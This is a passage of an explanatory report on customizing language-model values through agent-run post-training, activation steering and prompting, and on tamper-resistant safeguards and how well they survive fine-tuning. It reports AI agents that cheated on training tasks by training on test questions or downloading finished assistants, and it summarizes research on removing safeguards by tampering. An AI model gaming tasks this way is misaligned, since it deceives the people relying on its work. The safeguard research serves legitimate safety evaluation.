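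Across four base models and seven tests, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The developers' own assistants averaged 51.1%, and the base models scored 18.1% when the testers showed them a few examples first. Agents did much better on narrow targets. One trained Gemma 3 4B to call software functions with 89% accuracy, compared with 67% for Google's version.

Newer agents have closed much of the gap. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for agents that started from the base checkpoint of Qwen3 4B:

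| Test | Alibaba's assistant | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Trained by Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 84.0 | 93.5 | 47.0 |
| School mathematics | 82.2 | 75.0 | 51.5 |
| Health advice | 29.6 | 27.5 | 32.6 |
| Creative writing | 49.2 | 13.6 | 37.2 |
| Weighted average of seven tests | 44.8 | 36.5 | 30.8 |

Creative writing is probably the closest of these to value training, because it has no correct answer and a model grades the responses. In March the best agent in Rank and colleagues' tests averaged about 10% on it, so 37.2% is a large improvement, even allowing for the different mix of base models. Developers have since released stronger models than these two, so current agents may well do better.

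Customizers don't need a proprietary agent either. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on records of successful training projects raised its score on the benchmark from 13.1 to 30.0. The open-weight DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.4 without such training. These tests used a weaker accelerator and some datasets that were already downloaded, so the scores aren't strictly comparable with the original ones, although GPT-5.5 scored almost the same in both versions.

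AI agents are good at raising a numerical score, but there is no ready-made score for how well a model reflects a community's values. When Gao and colleagues built their training projects, they discarded those in which a judge model's scores varied too much from one reading to the next. Many projects to train values would probably fail the same test. Agents also cheat. Rank and colleagues caught some training on the test questions and others downloading a finished assistant instead of training the base checkpoint. A customizer who received such a download would get a renamed model that still had the developer's values, and might not notice if the model was polite.

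### What money and tools don't supply

Ai2 could tell whether a change to its recipe had helped because it had more than a dozen tests of skill. During development, it used 10% to 20% of its computing to run them. It also asked each candidate model informal questions and read the answers. A community that wants to change a model's values has to make its own tests of those values.

Checking a model's answers takes people's time. Suppose an academy writes 500 difficult cases that it keeps out of the training data, and three scholars spend five minutes each on every answer. Checking one version of the model takes 125 hours, and comparing ten versions takes 1,250. In practice, a grader model would assess most of the answers, and the scholars would check a sample to see how often they agree with it. This check matters even more if the grader also supplied the training signal, because the model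 may have learned to produce whatever the grader scores highly.

The training examples raise the same difficulty. Public datasets contain millions of solved mathematics problems, but far fewer worked examples of how a particular tradition handles a hard case. Another model can write these examples, but they may reflect that model's values. A church that pays $102,000 for a training run still has to decide what its model should tell a divorced member who wants to remarry, and its clergy may disagree.

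## Can steering a model while it runs replace retraining?

A church that can't afford a training run could change the model's behaviour while it runs, without changing its weights. Researchers call this inference-time steering. Ko did it with the four-sentence instruction that moved Qwen's answers about Taiwan much further than refusal ablation had. Other methods, which adjust the model's output probabilities or internal activity, require more access to the model.

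### Prompts, paired models and vectors

A system prompt is text the model reads before the user's first message. A Lutheran church might use one to tell the model to reason from scripture and the Lutheran confessions, and to mention where Lutherans disagree. System prompts work with any model that accepts instructions, including closed ones.

Proxy-tuning, described in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), transfers what a small model has learned to a large one. A community fine-tunes a small model and keeps an unmodified copy. Before each token, all three models score every possible next token, and the software combines the scores:

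s = s_large + (s_tuned − s_untuned)

Suppose the large model is partway through a sentence about caring for an ageing parent, and it gives "duty" a score of 1 and "choice" a score of 2. If those were the only options, "duty" would have a 27% chance. The tuned small model scores them 2.5 and 1, and its unmodified copy scores both 1, so tuning added 1.5 to "duty" and nothing to "choice". Adding these differences to the large model's scores gives 2.5 and 2, which raises the chance of "duty" to 62%.

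The method needs the large model's scores for its whole vocabulary, which providers of closed models rarely supply. The original version also needs models that split text into the same tokens. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this second requirement by working with bytes. It used a pair of one-billion-parameter Olmo 2 models to steer the base checkpoint of Llama 3.1 8B, and the combination did better than either the Llama checkpoint or the small tuned model alone. But the small model was tuned as a general assistant, so the experiment doesn't show how well moral views transfer.

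Activation steering changes the model's internal activity, so it requires the weights. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B). Steering adds a fixed list, or vector, to the activity at one or more layers:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the original activity, h' is the steered activity, v is the vector for a trait and α sets the strength. To estimate v, researchers usually run the model on text that shows the trait and text that doesn't, then subtract the average activity for the second from the average for the first.

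Suppose the trait is deference to tradition and the model has only three numbers per layer. Two deferential answers produce (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), which average (3, 1, 1). Two answers that ignore tradition produce (1, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 1), which average (1, 2, 1). The steering vector is the difference between the averages, (2, −1, 0). If a new question produces (1, 2, 1), adding half the vector (α = 0.5) gives (2, 1.5, 1), halfway to the deferential average. Adding three times the vector (α = 3) gives (7, −1, 1), which is unlike anything in the examples, and the later layers may produce nonsense from it.

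Runjin Chen and colleagues automated much of this process in their work on persona vectors, which Anthropic published in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait. It generates answers with and without the trait and takes the difference in the model's average activity between the two sets. Adding the resulting vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. The vectors can also be used for monitoring, so someone who has fine-tuned a model on the catechism could check whether it has also become more flattering without reading thousands of answers.

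### How steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning

Activation steering does poorly in the best-known comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). *AxBench* tested how well different methods could make two Gemma 2 models include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their answers to unrelated requests. It used 500 concepts, and every method that needed training data had up to 144 examples per concept. A judge model gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the request and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made the overall score zero. The table averages the results from two layers of each model.

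| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Vector learned by training (ReFT-r1) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Vector from difference in averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Vector from a sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits a model's activity into many features, which people can label and use for steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes its low ranking on *AxBench*. The *AxBench* concepts also tended to be about particular words or things, and getting a model to mention a bridge is a different task from getting it to reason within a moral tradition. Prompting improved by half on the larger model while the other methods barely changed or got worse, which may be the most relevant result for people customizing models.

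Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, ran a similar comparison on values. They used Schwartz's theory, a psychological framework of 19 basic values such as tradition, achievement and care for others. They selected 152 varied value profiles from a survey of Americans and wrote scenarios in which two values conflict. For each question, the targeted methods picked the two relevant values that mattered most to the person. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. "Match" is the rank correlation between the person's priorities and those a judge model found in the answer. "Logic" is a judge's rating of the argument from 1 to 5.

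| Method | Match | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Prompt with the whole profile | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Prompt with the relevant values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Activation steering | 0.34 | 3.46 |
| LoRA, one add-on per value | 0.38 | 3.70 |
| Steering plus targeted prompt | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| LoRA plus targeted prompt | 0.52 | 3.41 |

A good prompt did as well as fine-tuning, and combining the two did better than either. Naming the relevant values worked better than describing all 19, so a church might get more from a few principles chosen for each question than from pasting in its whole creed. But the prompt made only a small difference to human raters' scores for how strongly answers expressed the targeted values, raising the average from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale.

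Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) also found in *VIAS* that prompts and vectors work best together. They tested workplace scenarios that each involved several of 21 organisational values, such as confidentiality and innovation, and counted an answer as a success only if it respected all the relevant values. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in 60.8% of scenarios unaided, 67.4% with a prompt listing the values, and 69.6% with the prompt and a vector. The vector helped Phi-3.5-mini more, raising its score from 60.5% with the prompt alone to 72.6%. LoRA fine-tuning reached only about 64% on both models, though Mittal and colleagues tried only one training recipe.

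Steering can also change how a model reasons about moral questions. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), vectors for rule-based and consequence-based thinking shifted a Qwen model's answers about as much as rewriting the question in those terms. Rewriting the question is easier, though, and doesn't require access to the model's weights.

### Traits that move together

A community may want a model to value one thing more without changing its other values, but steering vectors are often too imprecise for this. Mittal and colleagues first built vectors in the usual way, by contrasting answers that followed all the relevant values with answers that violated them. The vectors for different values pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 means identical directions. They had apparently captured general obedience to the rules. Contrasting prompts that differed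 in only one value reduced the similarity to between 0.09 and 0.45, but still didn't give independent control of each value.

Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, had the same difficulty with a questionnaire that scores five moral concerns from 6 to 36. A vector meant to increase loyalty in a small Gemma 4 model raised loyalty by 5.7 points, but it also raised respect for authority by 8.4 and concern for purity by 5.9. In two Qwen models, the loyalty vector nearly erased the differences among the five concerns. A short prompt describing an ordinary Norwegian worked much better, reducing the distance from the average Norwegian respondent by 44% in Gemma and 62% in the larger Qwen model. They built each vector from a single pair of sentences, and averaging over many pairs would probably have worked better.

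Some of this spillover reflects how values are related in people. Among the 1,282 Norwegians in the comparison sample, loyalty, authority and purity were also strongly correlated. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) found that vectors made by averaging contrasting examples partly reproduced this circle, so strengthening one value also strengthened its neighbours and weakened its opposites. Vectors trained directly to produce the desired answers changed the target values about as well, but their effects on other values were less predictable.

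The results also suggest that steering is more orderly before post-training. The arrangement of the averaged vectors correlated with Schwartz's circle at 0.46 in the base checkpoint of Qwen3.5-9B and at 0.24 in the post-trained assistant. Larger models matched the circle better, which is encouraging for steering them.

Prompts have side effects too. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) told models to endorse or reject particular moral values and found that the models' positions on a political test shifted markedly. A church that prompts a model to show more respect for authority may therefore also change its answers about taxes. This side effect may be weaker with activation steering. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering moral concerns produced the expected political shift in only 4 of 14 cases.

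### What strong steering damages

In *AxBench*, increasing α made every steering method worse at following the user's request. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's logic ratings also fell as personalization grew stronger, although human raters were more lenient than the judge model, giving the combination of LoRA and a prompt 3.88 compared with the judge's 3.41. Answers steered towards personal values such as power, achievement and independence were rated lowest, averaging 2.78 with a vector and a prompt. Values such as power and achievement were also the hardest to instil, probably because they conflict with the cautious, caring manner that developers train into assistants. Steering may therefore have a weaker effect and produce worse arguments for a community whose outlook differs more from the developer's.

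Political steering can also damage accuracy. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that separates Republican from Democratic text. Steering along it reversed the model's stance on some issues. Given the opening words "Medicare for All would", the model described fairer healthcare when steered left and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. But the steered model also invented quotations from real politicians and doctors, even at the lowest strength Tam tried. Since the direction came from politicians' tweets, the model may have been imitating how partisans write, including their habit of quoting allies. A party that used such a model to write leaflets would have to check every quotation.

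Other changes are easier to miss. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) gives an example in which a model's answer first weighed the benefits of an immediate holiday against those of a longer one later. After steering, the answer stated only a preference for waiting. A seminary tutor would need to provide the missing reasoning, but a test that recorded only the choice would not detect its loss.

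### Long conversations and agents

A model that expresses the right values in its first answer may not do so in its fifteenth. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured this drift in three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers averaged each model's activity while it played many characters, from editor to ghost, and subtracted this from its activity as an ordinary assistant. The model's position along the resulting direction measures how assistant-like it is at any moment. The models stayed close to their usual character when helping simulated users with code or writing, but drifted in conversations that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI. That is a bad sign for churches, because their members are likely to make the kind of emotional disclosures that caused drift.

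Lu and colleagues reduced drift by steering only when necessary. Their method, activation capping, uses the rule

h' = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activity lies along the assistant direction, and τ is the lowest acceptable value. If τ is 5 and the activity measures 3, the method adds 2v, and if it measures 6, nothing changes. On prompts that used role-play to elicit harmful answers, capping cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. This stabilised the developer's assistant. A community could try capping along the direction of its own character, but Lu and colleagues didn't test that.

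A written persona can last longer than these results suggest. In *ANIMASK* (2026), six models played characters in long simulated stories. When given an explicit description of the character, the models averaged 87 to 96 out of 100 on the character's knowledge, relationships and traits, and their scores typically did not decline over the story. Without the description, they gradually lost the character. However, the study excluded characters whose descriptions had too little effect, which were 17% to 34% of the total, depending on the model.

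*Echoing* (2025) describes a different problem, in which agents negotiating with other agents lose their assigned role, so that one acting for a customer might begin to talk like the seller. In their reasoning, the agents rarely checked whose side they were on. A prompt that asks an agent to bargain honestly for its user may therefore need repeating during the task, whereas a steering vector acts on every token.

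### Steering a model that reasons

Most of these experiments used small chat models that answer directly. In a reasoning model, steering also affects the chain of thought, and most of its effect on the answer may come through that. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) steered small models towards emotions such as fear before they made decisions about risk. In several tasks, steering only the chain of thought changed their choices about as much as steering both the chain of thought and the answer.

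A long chain of thought also gives the model more chances to return to its trained values. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studied scenarios in which pressure led models to act against their own moral judgement. Asking the models to think about what was at stake moved their choices back towards that judgement. If steering works like pressure, a reasoning model might reason its way out of a value that a community had steered it towards. But the comparison is loose, because a steering vector can also change the reasoning.

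Models sometimes recover from steering partway through an answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models towards irrelevant subjects, such as body positions when the question was about probability. In 3.8% of its answers, Llama 3.3 70B wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer, although the steering was still on. Four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. Steering a model towards a value, such as deference to tradition, might not provoke such corrections, because its answers would still be on topic.

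Steering can also affect reasoning skill unpredictably. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) steered models with vectors for stages of problem-solving, such as planning and checking, at chosen points in the chain of thought. This improved the accuracy of three models and substantially reduced that of a fourth. A community would need to repeat its skills tests on each model it steers.

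### Cost, sharing and depth

The table compares what each method requires in practice. The file sizes are for a vector at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and a rank-64 LoRA add-on at every layer.

| Method | Access needed | Extra work per answer | What people share | Moving to a new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Any model that accepts one | Reading the prompt | A page of text | Reuse the text |
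| Proxy-tuning | Scores for every token | Running two small models | A small tuned model | Reuse the small model |
| Steering vector | Weights | Almost none | About 8 kilobytes | Estimate it again |
| LoRA | Weights or a training service | Little or none | About 340 megabytes | Train again |

If a community distributes a model for others to run, users can easily delete the prompt or switch off the vector, whereas values trained into the weights stay until someone retrains them. The community can keep control of the prompt and vector by running the model as a service for its members, but hosting the largest models is expensive.

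Fine-tuning doesn't always change a model more deeply than prompting does. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gave models the personas of people from earlier eras, then challenged them on false claims those people would have believed. Models fine-tuned on ordinary persona examples defended the claims 14% of the time, and often retracted them while staying in character. The fuller method from *Open Character Training* raised this to 62% for Llama 3.3 70B and 42% for Qwen3 8B. The Llama model also became 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original to deny things we now know to be true. Prompting and ordinary fine-tuning produced no comparable change in the models' internal measures of truth. A community that wants a model with firm moral commitments should check that the training hasn't also given it false beliefs about medicine or history.

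### Do closed models make weight access less necessary?

If prompting improves as models get better, a community might do well with a closed model and a carefully written prompt. Poole and Jahanbakhsh provide some evidence for this. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a closed Google model, their targeted prompt raised the match with people's values from 0.06 to 0.35, close to the 0.37 it reached on Llama. But combining the prompt with LoRA on Llama reached 0.52, and people can't add their own LoRA to a closed model unless the provider allows it. Like Llama, Gemini responded less to personal values than to social ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is an older, inexpensive model, so current closed models may follow such prompts much better.

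Personas may also determine the actions of some closed models less often than those of others. *ANIMASK* examined the decisions where a model with a persona and one without it disagreed. The persona determined the action 54% to 68% of the time in five of the models, but 36% of the time in Gemini.

Even a model that follows prompts perfectly is subject to its provider's rules. Usage policies commonly forbid help with weapons, fraud and harassment. Some also restrict political campaigning, which could exclude a party's canvassing assistant but probably not a seminary's tutor. Developers also train closed models to keep to some principles regardless of the prompt.

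The provider can also change or retire the model, and a prompt that worked on one version may work differently on the next. Privacy is another reason to prefer open weights. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that value profiles are sensitive personal data and could help someone tailor persuasive messages to a particular person. A church that tailors advice to its members' values can keep their profiles on its own machines if it runs an open-weight model, but has to send them to the provider if it uses a closed one.

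## Will tamper-resistant safeguards also lock in values?

A church that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can retrain it on whatever data the church chooses. Someone else can just as easily retrain the model to remove a hazard safeguard, so some researchers are trying to build models whose safeguards survive deliberate changes to the weights, a property they call tamper resistance. Few communities would object to a model that permanently refuses to help make nerve agents. But weights that resist training towards one goal might also resist training towards others, and the church might then be unable to train its own values into the model.

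### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), one of the best-known attempts to train this resistance into a finished model. They gave Llama 3 8B an ordinary safeguard that scrambles its internal activity when it reads hazardous text. TAR then repeats a cycle 750 times:

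1. The software trains a temporary copy of the model on hazardous material for up to 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. It measures how much of the safeguard survives in the copy.
3. It adjusts the original weights so that the attack would achieve less, while trying to preserve the model's ordinary skills.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

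where attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and E averages over many attacks. L_TR is high when the safeguard has failed, and L_retain is high when the model has lost ordinary skill. The two λ values set how much each loss counts.

Suppose one version of the model has a safeguard loss of 0.5 and a skill loss of 2.0, and another has losses of 0.3 and 2.5. If both λ values are 1, the totals are 2.5 and 2.8, so the more skilled version is better by TAR's measure. Raising λ_TR to 4, as in the main experiments, changes the totals to 4.0 and 3.7, which makes the safer version better.

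The table shows the biology results as percentages of questions answered correctly. The hazard test covers expert knowledge that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Guessing would score 25%.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | General knowledge | Hazard test before tampering | Hazard test after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Ordinary safeguard only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
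| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

Tampering removed most of the ordinary safeguard's protection but left most of TAR's intact. However, TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by 12.6 points. With λ_TR set to 1, the model scored 62.5% on general knowledge and, after tampering, 39.9% on the hazard test, so the last few points of protection came with a large loss of general knowledge.

Other defences try to make harmful training slow. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, start from the fact that training follows the gradient, the direction in which the loss falls fastest. A small step of length ρ lowers the loss by about

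ρ · ‖∇L‖

where ‖∇L‖ is the size of the gradient. With a step of 0.01, a gradient of size 5 lowers the loss by 0.05, but a gradient of size 0.1 lowers it by only 0.001. Their method, BECON, puts the model on a plateau where the gradient for harmful data is small. It also makes the surrounding landscape very steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, which tends to slow training further. They report that protected models "largely" keep their ability to learn harmless tasks.

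### Keeping hazardous knowledge out of pretraining

A developer can also try to keep a model from acquiring the knowledge at all. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering text related to biological weapons out of the pretraining data. The filtering had two stages because checking every document carefully would take too much computing.

In the first stage, software searched each document for terms on a blocklist. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by the research group that led the project, reports a list of about 6,000 terms and a collection of over 400 million documents. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed immediately. In the second stage, a small language model classified documents with two or more listed terms as containing either hazardous biology or something harmless, such as a school lesson on cells. The filtering used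 less than 1% as much computing as the training.

The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, changing only the filtering. The strictest version removed every document the blocklist caught. A milder version did the same for most of the training but used both filtering stages for the final 50 billion tokens, which reduced the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. On the harder form of the hazard test, where the model couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities were about the same as the unfiltered model's, although EleutherAI mentions a slight fall in general knowledge with the strictest filter.

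O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of scientific papers. The models learned some of it but still ended up with less of this knowledge than the unfiltered model. The researchers estimate that filtering resisted tampering more than ten times as well as the best safeguards added after pretraining. EleutherAI calls this resistance rather than robustness because a model would eventually learn anything given enough good data.

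The experiment was limited to small models that had not been trained as assistants, and to multiple-choice tests. A filtered model can still use hazardous information in its prompt. The researchers tried to strengthen the protection by adding false documents about the filtered subjects, but this didn't help and often raised the models' scores on the hazard test. Results on larger models may depend on the details of the filter, since Casper and colleagues cite an evaluation in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

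### How researchers score resistance

A test that checks a model only before and after tampering can't distinguish a safeguard that failed at once from one that nearly lasted. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore measure the model every 100 steps during 500 steps of tampering. At each step t they calculate

Safety(t) × Capability(t)

where Safety(t) is the share of hazard questions the model gets wrong, and Capability(t) is its average accuracy on three general tests. They then add up the products over the whole run. Their published scores can be read as averages, where 1 would be perfect.

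Here are three imaginary models, each measured six times.

| Model | Safety at steps 0, 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 | Capability throughout | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard fails late | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| Safeguard fails early | 0.8, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.23 |
| Safe but barely works | 0.95 at every step | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The first two models finish in the same state, but the first scores nearly twice as high because its safeguard lasted longer. The third never becomes dangerous and scores lowest, because it isn't very useful for any task.

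TAR's result resembled the third row. Llama 3 8B with TAR came last among the 11 models that Dahlgren and Muhamed tested, with a score given as 0.145 in their ranking and 0.161 in their discussion of it. Its average safety was 0.917, so it got only about 8% of the hazard questions right. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Latent adversarial training, another defence, scored 0.321, about the same as an unprotected Llama 3.1 8B at 0.316. Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini, which has no special defence, scored highest at 0.358. The score may be too high for models that know little about biology to begin with, and each test had only 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

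*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, February 2026), the broadest comparison so far, applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Two of the nine were harmless fine-tuning of the sort an ordinary customizer might do. The study rated harmfulness from 0 to 1 and counted only tampering that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on a difficult general exam. Every model's worst-case harmfulness score was above 0.74, and early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results.

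Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B with published defences. TAR lowered worst-case harmfulness the most, from 0.88 to about 0.76, but the model it protected scored only 18% on the exam, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model. CRL preserved the exam score but lowered worst-case harmfulness only to 0.87. The other three defences generally didn't help.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves and averaged harmfulness over the malicious kinds of tampering. TAR reduced this average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. With CRL, Booster, RSN-Tune and SDD, the average stayed within 0.04 of the unprotected versions' on two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine did worst overall. They cut the Llama models' exam scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, yet average harmfulness after tampering was still at least 0.70.

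These results are much weaker than many developers of defences have claimed. Tamirisa and colleagues describe resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, though they claim only "hundreds" in the summary of their revised paper. After the first release, they found that a software fault had made some of their tests too easy. After they fixed it, the protection was consistent for 500 steps but varied by step 1,000. Casper and colleagues write that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while tests by other teams put the best methods at several hundred steps. In a talk in November 2025, Casper gave a lower estimate of "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best".

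Some of the gap may come from the use of different units. If each step uses 16 examples, 300 steps cover 4,800 examples, so "thousands of examples" and "several hundred steps" can describe the same result. Still, outside tests have broken many defences, according to *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *A Few Steps Further* (2026). The latter found that protection had weakened by the end of all 72 training runs on defended models.

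### What happens to harmless retraining

Someone who wants to change a protected model's values needs to know how well it still learns harmless things. Few researchers have measured this. The table gives the most relevant results, none of which involved training a model to hold different values.

| Safeguard | Harmless training data | Did the model learn it? | Did the safeguard hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
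| TAR for biology | Economics | Economics score rose from 59.7% to 64.7% | Mostly (hazard test 28.1% to 30.1%) |
| TAR for chemistry | Economics | Economics score rose from 58.6% to 62.8% | Yes (hazard test 28.4% to 27.5%) |
| Filtered pretraining | Wikipedia text | Not reported | Yes |
| Circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining | Wikipedia text | Not reported | No |
| CRL | Various harmless data | Not reported | Partly (harmfulness 0.26, against 0.35 without CRL) |

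The economics results are encouraging for people who want to customize models, since they show that a model with TAR can still learn. But Tamirisa and colleagues didn't report how much an unprotected model gained from the same training, so TAR may have slowed the learning without blocking it. Economics is also far removed from pathogens and poisons, so the results may not carry over to subjects closer to them.

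Tamirisa and colleagues warn that TAR could be harder to use when a user's training data overlaps with the material it guards against. The retrained model may become worse in general. For example, a Quaker peace group might train a model with a chemical safeguard on decades of its own writing against chemical weapons. Most of that writing would be about conscience and treaties, but some might be technical enough to resemble the guarded material. The group could end up with a damaged model and not know why. A synagogue that trained the same model on commentary about the Sabbath would probably not have this problem.

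Methods like BECON raise a similar concern. They are meant to flatten the gradient for harmful data only, but all training data updates the same weights. The more a community's texts resemble the harmful examples, the more slowly the model may learn from them. This is a guess, which a developer could test by retraining a protected model on texts about just war, drug policy or medical ethics. Anyone choosing a protected model would also want to know what data the developer used to build the safeguard.

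Filtering training data shouldn't lock in values, because it doesn't impair the model's ability to learn. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering can't prevent general tendencies, such as "aligning with a particular set of principles". A model that has never read about enhancing viruses should therefore still be able to learn to reason from Stoic or socialist principles.

A filtered model may have less knowledge to reason with, though. A hospital ethics board that wants advice on risky virus research would find it poorly informed, although the board could put the relevant papers in the prompt. The strict blocklist also removed many harmless documents.

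Tamper resistance can also help people who customize models, such as a Catholic school that might otherwise weaken a hazard safeguard by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that a carefully tuned version of the Booster defence reduced harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 against a much weaker form of tampering than in their main tests. Defences that fail against a determined attacker may therefore still be enough for a school that only wants to avoid accidents.

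### Could a developer protect values on purpose?

TAR's formula works with any behaviour the developer can score. Tamirisa and colleagues used it both to restrict hazardous knowledge and to protect refusals. For refusals, they replaced the hazardous-knowledge loss with the DPO loss, computed on pairs where the preferred answer refuses a harmful request and the rejected one complies. A developer could instead write pairs about abortion, monarchy or Taiwan, simulate attempts to retrain the model towards other positions, and penalise the model when an attempt succeeds.

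The refusal experiment suggests that TAR would do a poor job of locking in values. After tampering, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the model with TAR, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary one. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3. It had protected knowledge far better than it protected refusals, and values may be even harder to protect because they are more complex than refusals.

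Values are harder to remove from training data than technical knowledge is. A developer can find most of the documents that explain how to modify a virus, but ideas about duty, fairness and authority appear in novels, court rulings and arguments about football. Removing every text that contains them would leave very little to train on.

A useful assistant also has to be able to explain outlooks that differ from its own. Explaining the Reformation requires knowledge of how Calvinists reason, and once a model has that knowledge, a customizer only has to make it answer that way by default. A developer could leave that knowledge out, but the model would then be useless to historians and to most novelists writing about seventeenth-century Scotland.

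The developer also has to define what counts as tampering. The hazard test has right answers, so a developer using TAR can measure whether an attack has succeeded, but nobody has such a test for whether a model has become too deferential to parents. The developer would also have to anticipate every outlook someone might want to teach, even though existing defences struggle with a single, well-defined goal. Customers often fine-tune models to use a house style or play a character, so a model that resisted every change of character would lose much of its commercial appeal.

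Facts are an exception, because some political positions depend on them. Refusal ablation exposed what Qwen had already learned about the 1989 Tiananmen killings. If a developer filtered accounts of the killings out of the pretraining data, ablation would expose much less, and a customizer would have to teach the model the history as well as train it to discuss it. That is probably manageable for one event, given how much has been written about it. Casper and colleagues also report that filtering is less durable for niche scientific topics than for whole fields. Restoring a country's entire modern history would be much harder.

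Values that a developer adds during pretraining can last through ordinary post-training, but Tice and colleagues didn't test whether they survive attempts to reverse them. Even if a developer managed to lock a model's values into its weights, a community could still change many of its answers with a system prompt.

### A reason to release more, or a moving target?

People who want more open models have a good reason to support narrow safeguards. If a developer could show that a model has almost no knowledge of biological weapons and is hard to train on the subject, it would have less reason to keep the weights private. In a statement from the University of Oxford, Casper said that filtering could help developers "balance safety and innovation in open-source AI". EleutherAI, which publishes open models, argues that safeguards for such models should suit the ways people use them, including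 fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab's work on separating dangerous abilities from general ones could make such safeguards narrower.

Developers may also have a legal motive. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that under American tort law, a developer that fails to take reasonable precautions could be liable if criminals can easily adapt its model to cause serious harm. A safeguard that survives retraining would be evidence that the developer took care. Without such a safeguard, a cautious legal department might prefer not to release the weights at all, which would be worse for people who want to customize the model than a release with its virology knowledge removed.

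Critics reply that tamper resistance weakens as computing gets cheaper. A safeguard that costs $10,000 to undo today would cost $1,250 in three years if prices halved every year. The cost of training a comparable model without the safeguard also limits the protection, because nobody would pay more than that to undo it, and that cost is falling too. Casper and colleagues say that even thousands of steps of tampering may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. AI agents that can run training jobs also reduce the need for expertise.

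O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be a bigger obstacle than computing. The dataset and tests they used for hazardous biology cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they are fairly harmless stand-ins. Really dangerous material might be harder to assemble because fewer people have the expertise. But they say nobody understands well how the effort of making such a dataset relates to its effectiveness.

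More capable models may also make better use of documents they are given, so gaps in their own knowledge could matter less. Those gaps may still offer some protection, since human experts find and judge technical information better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

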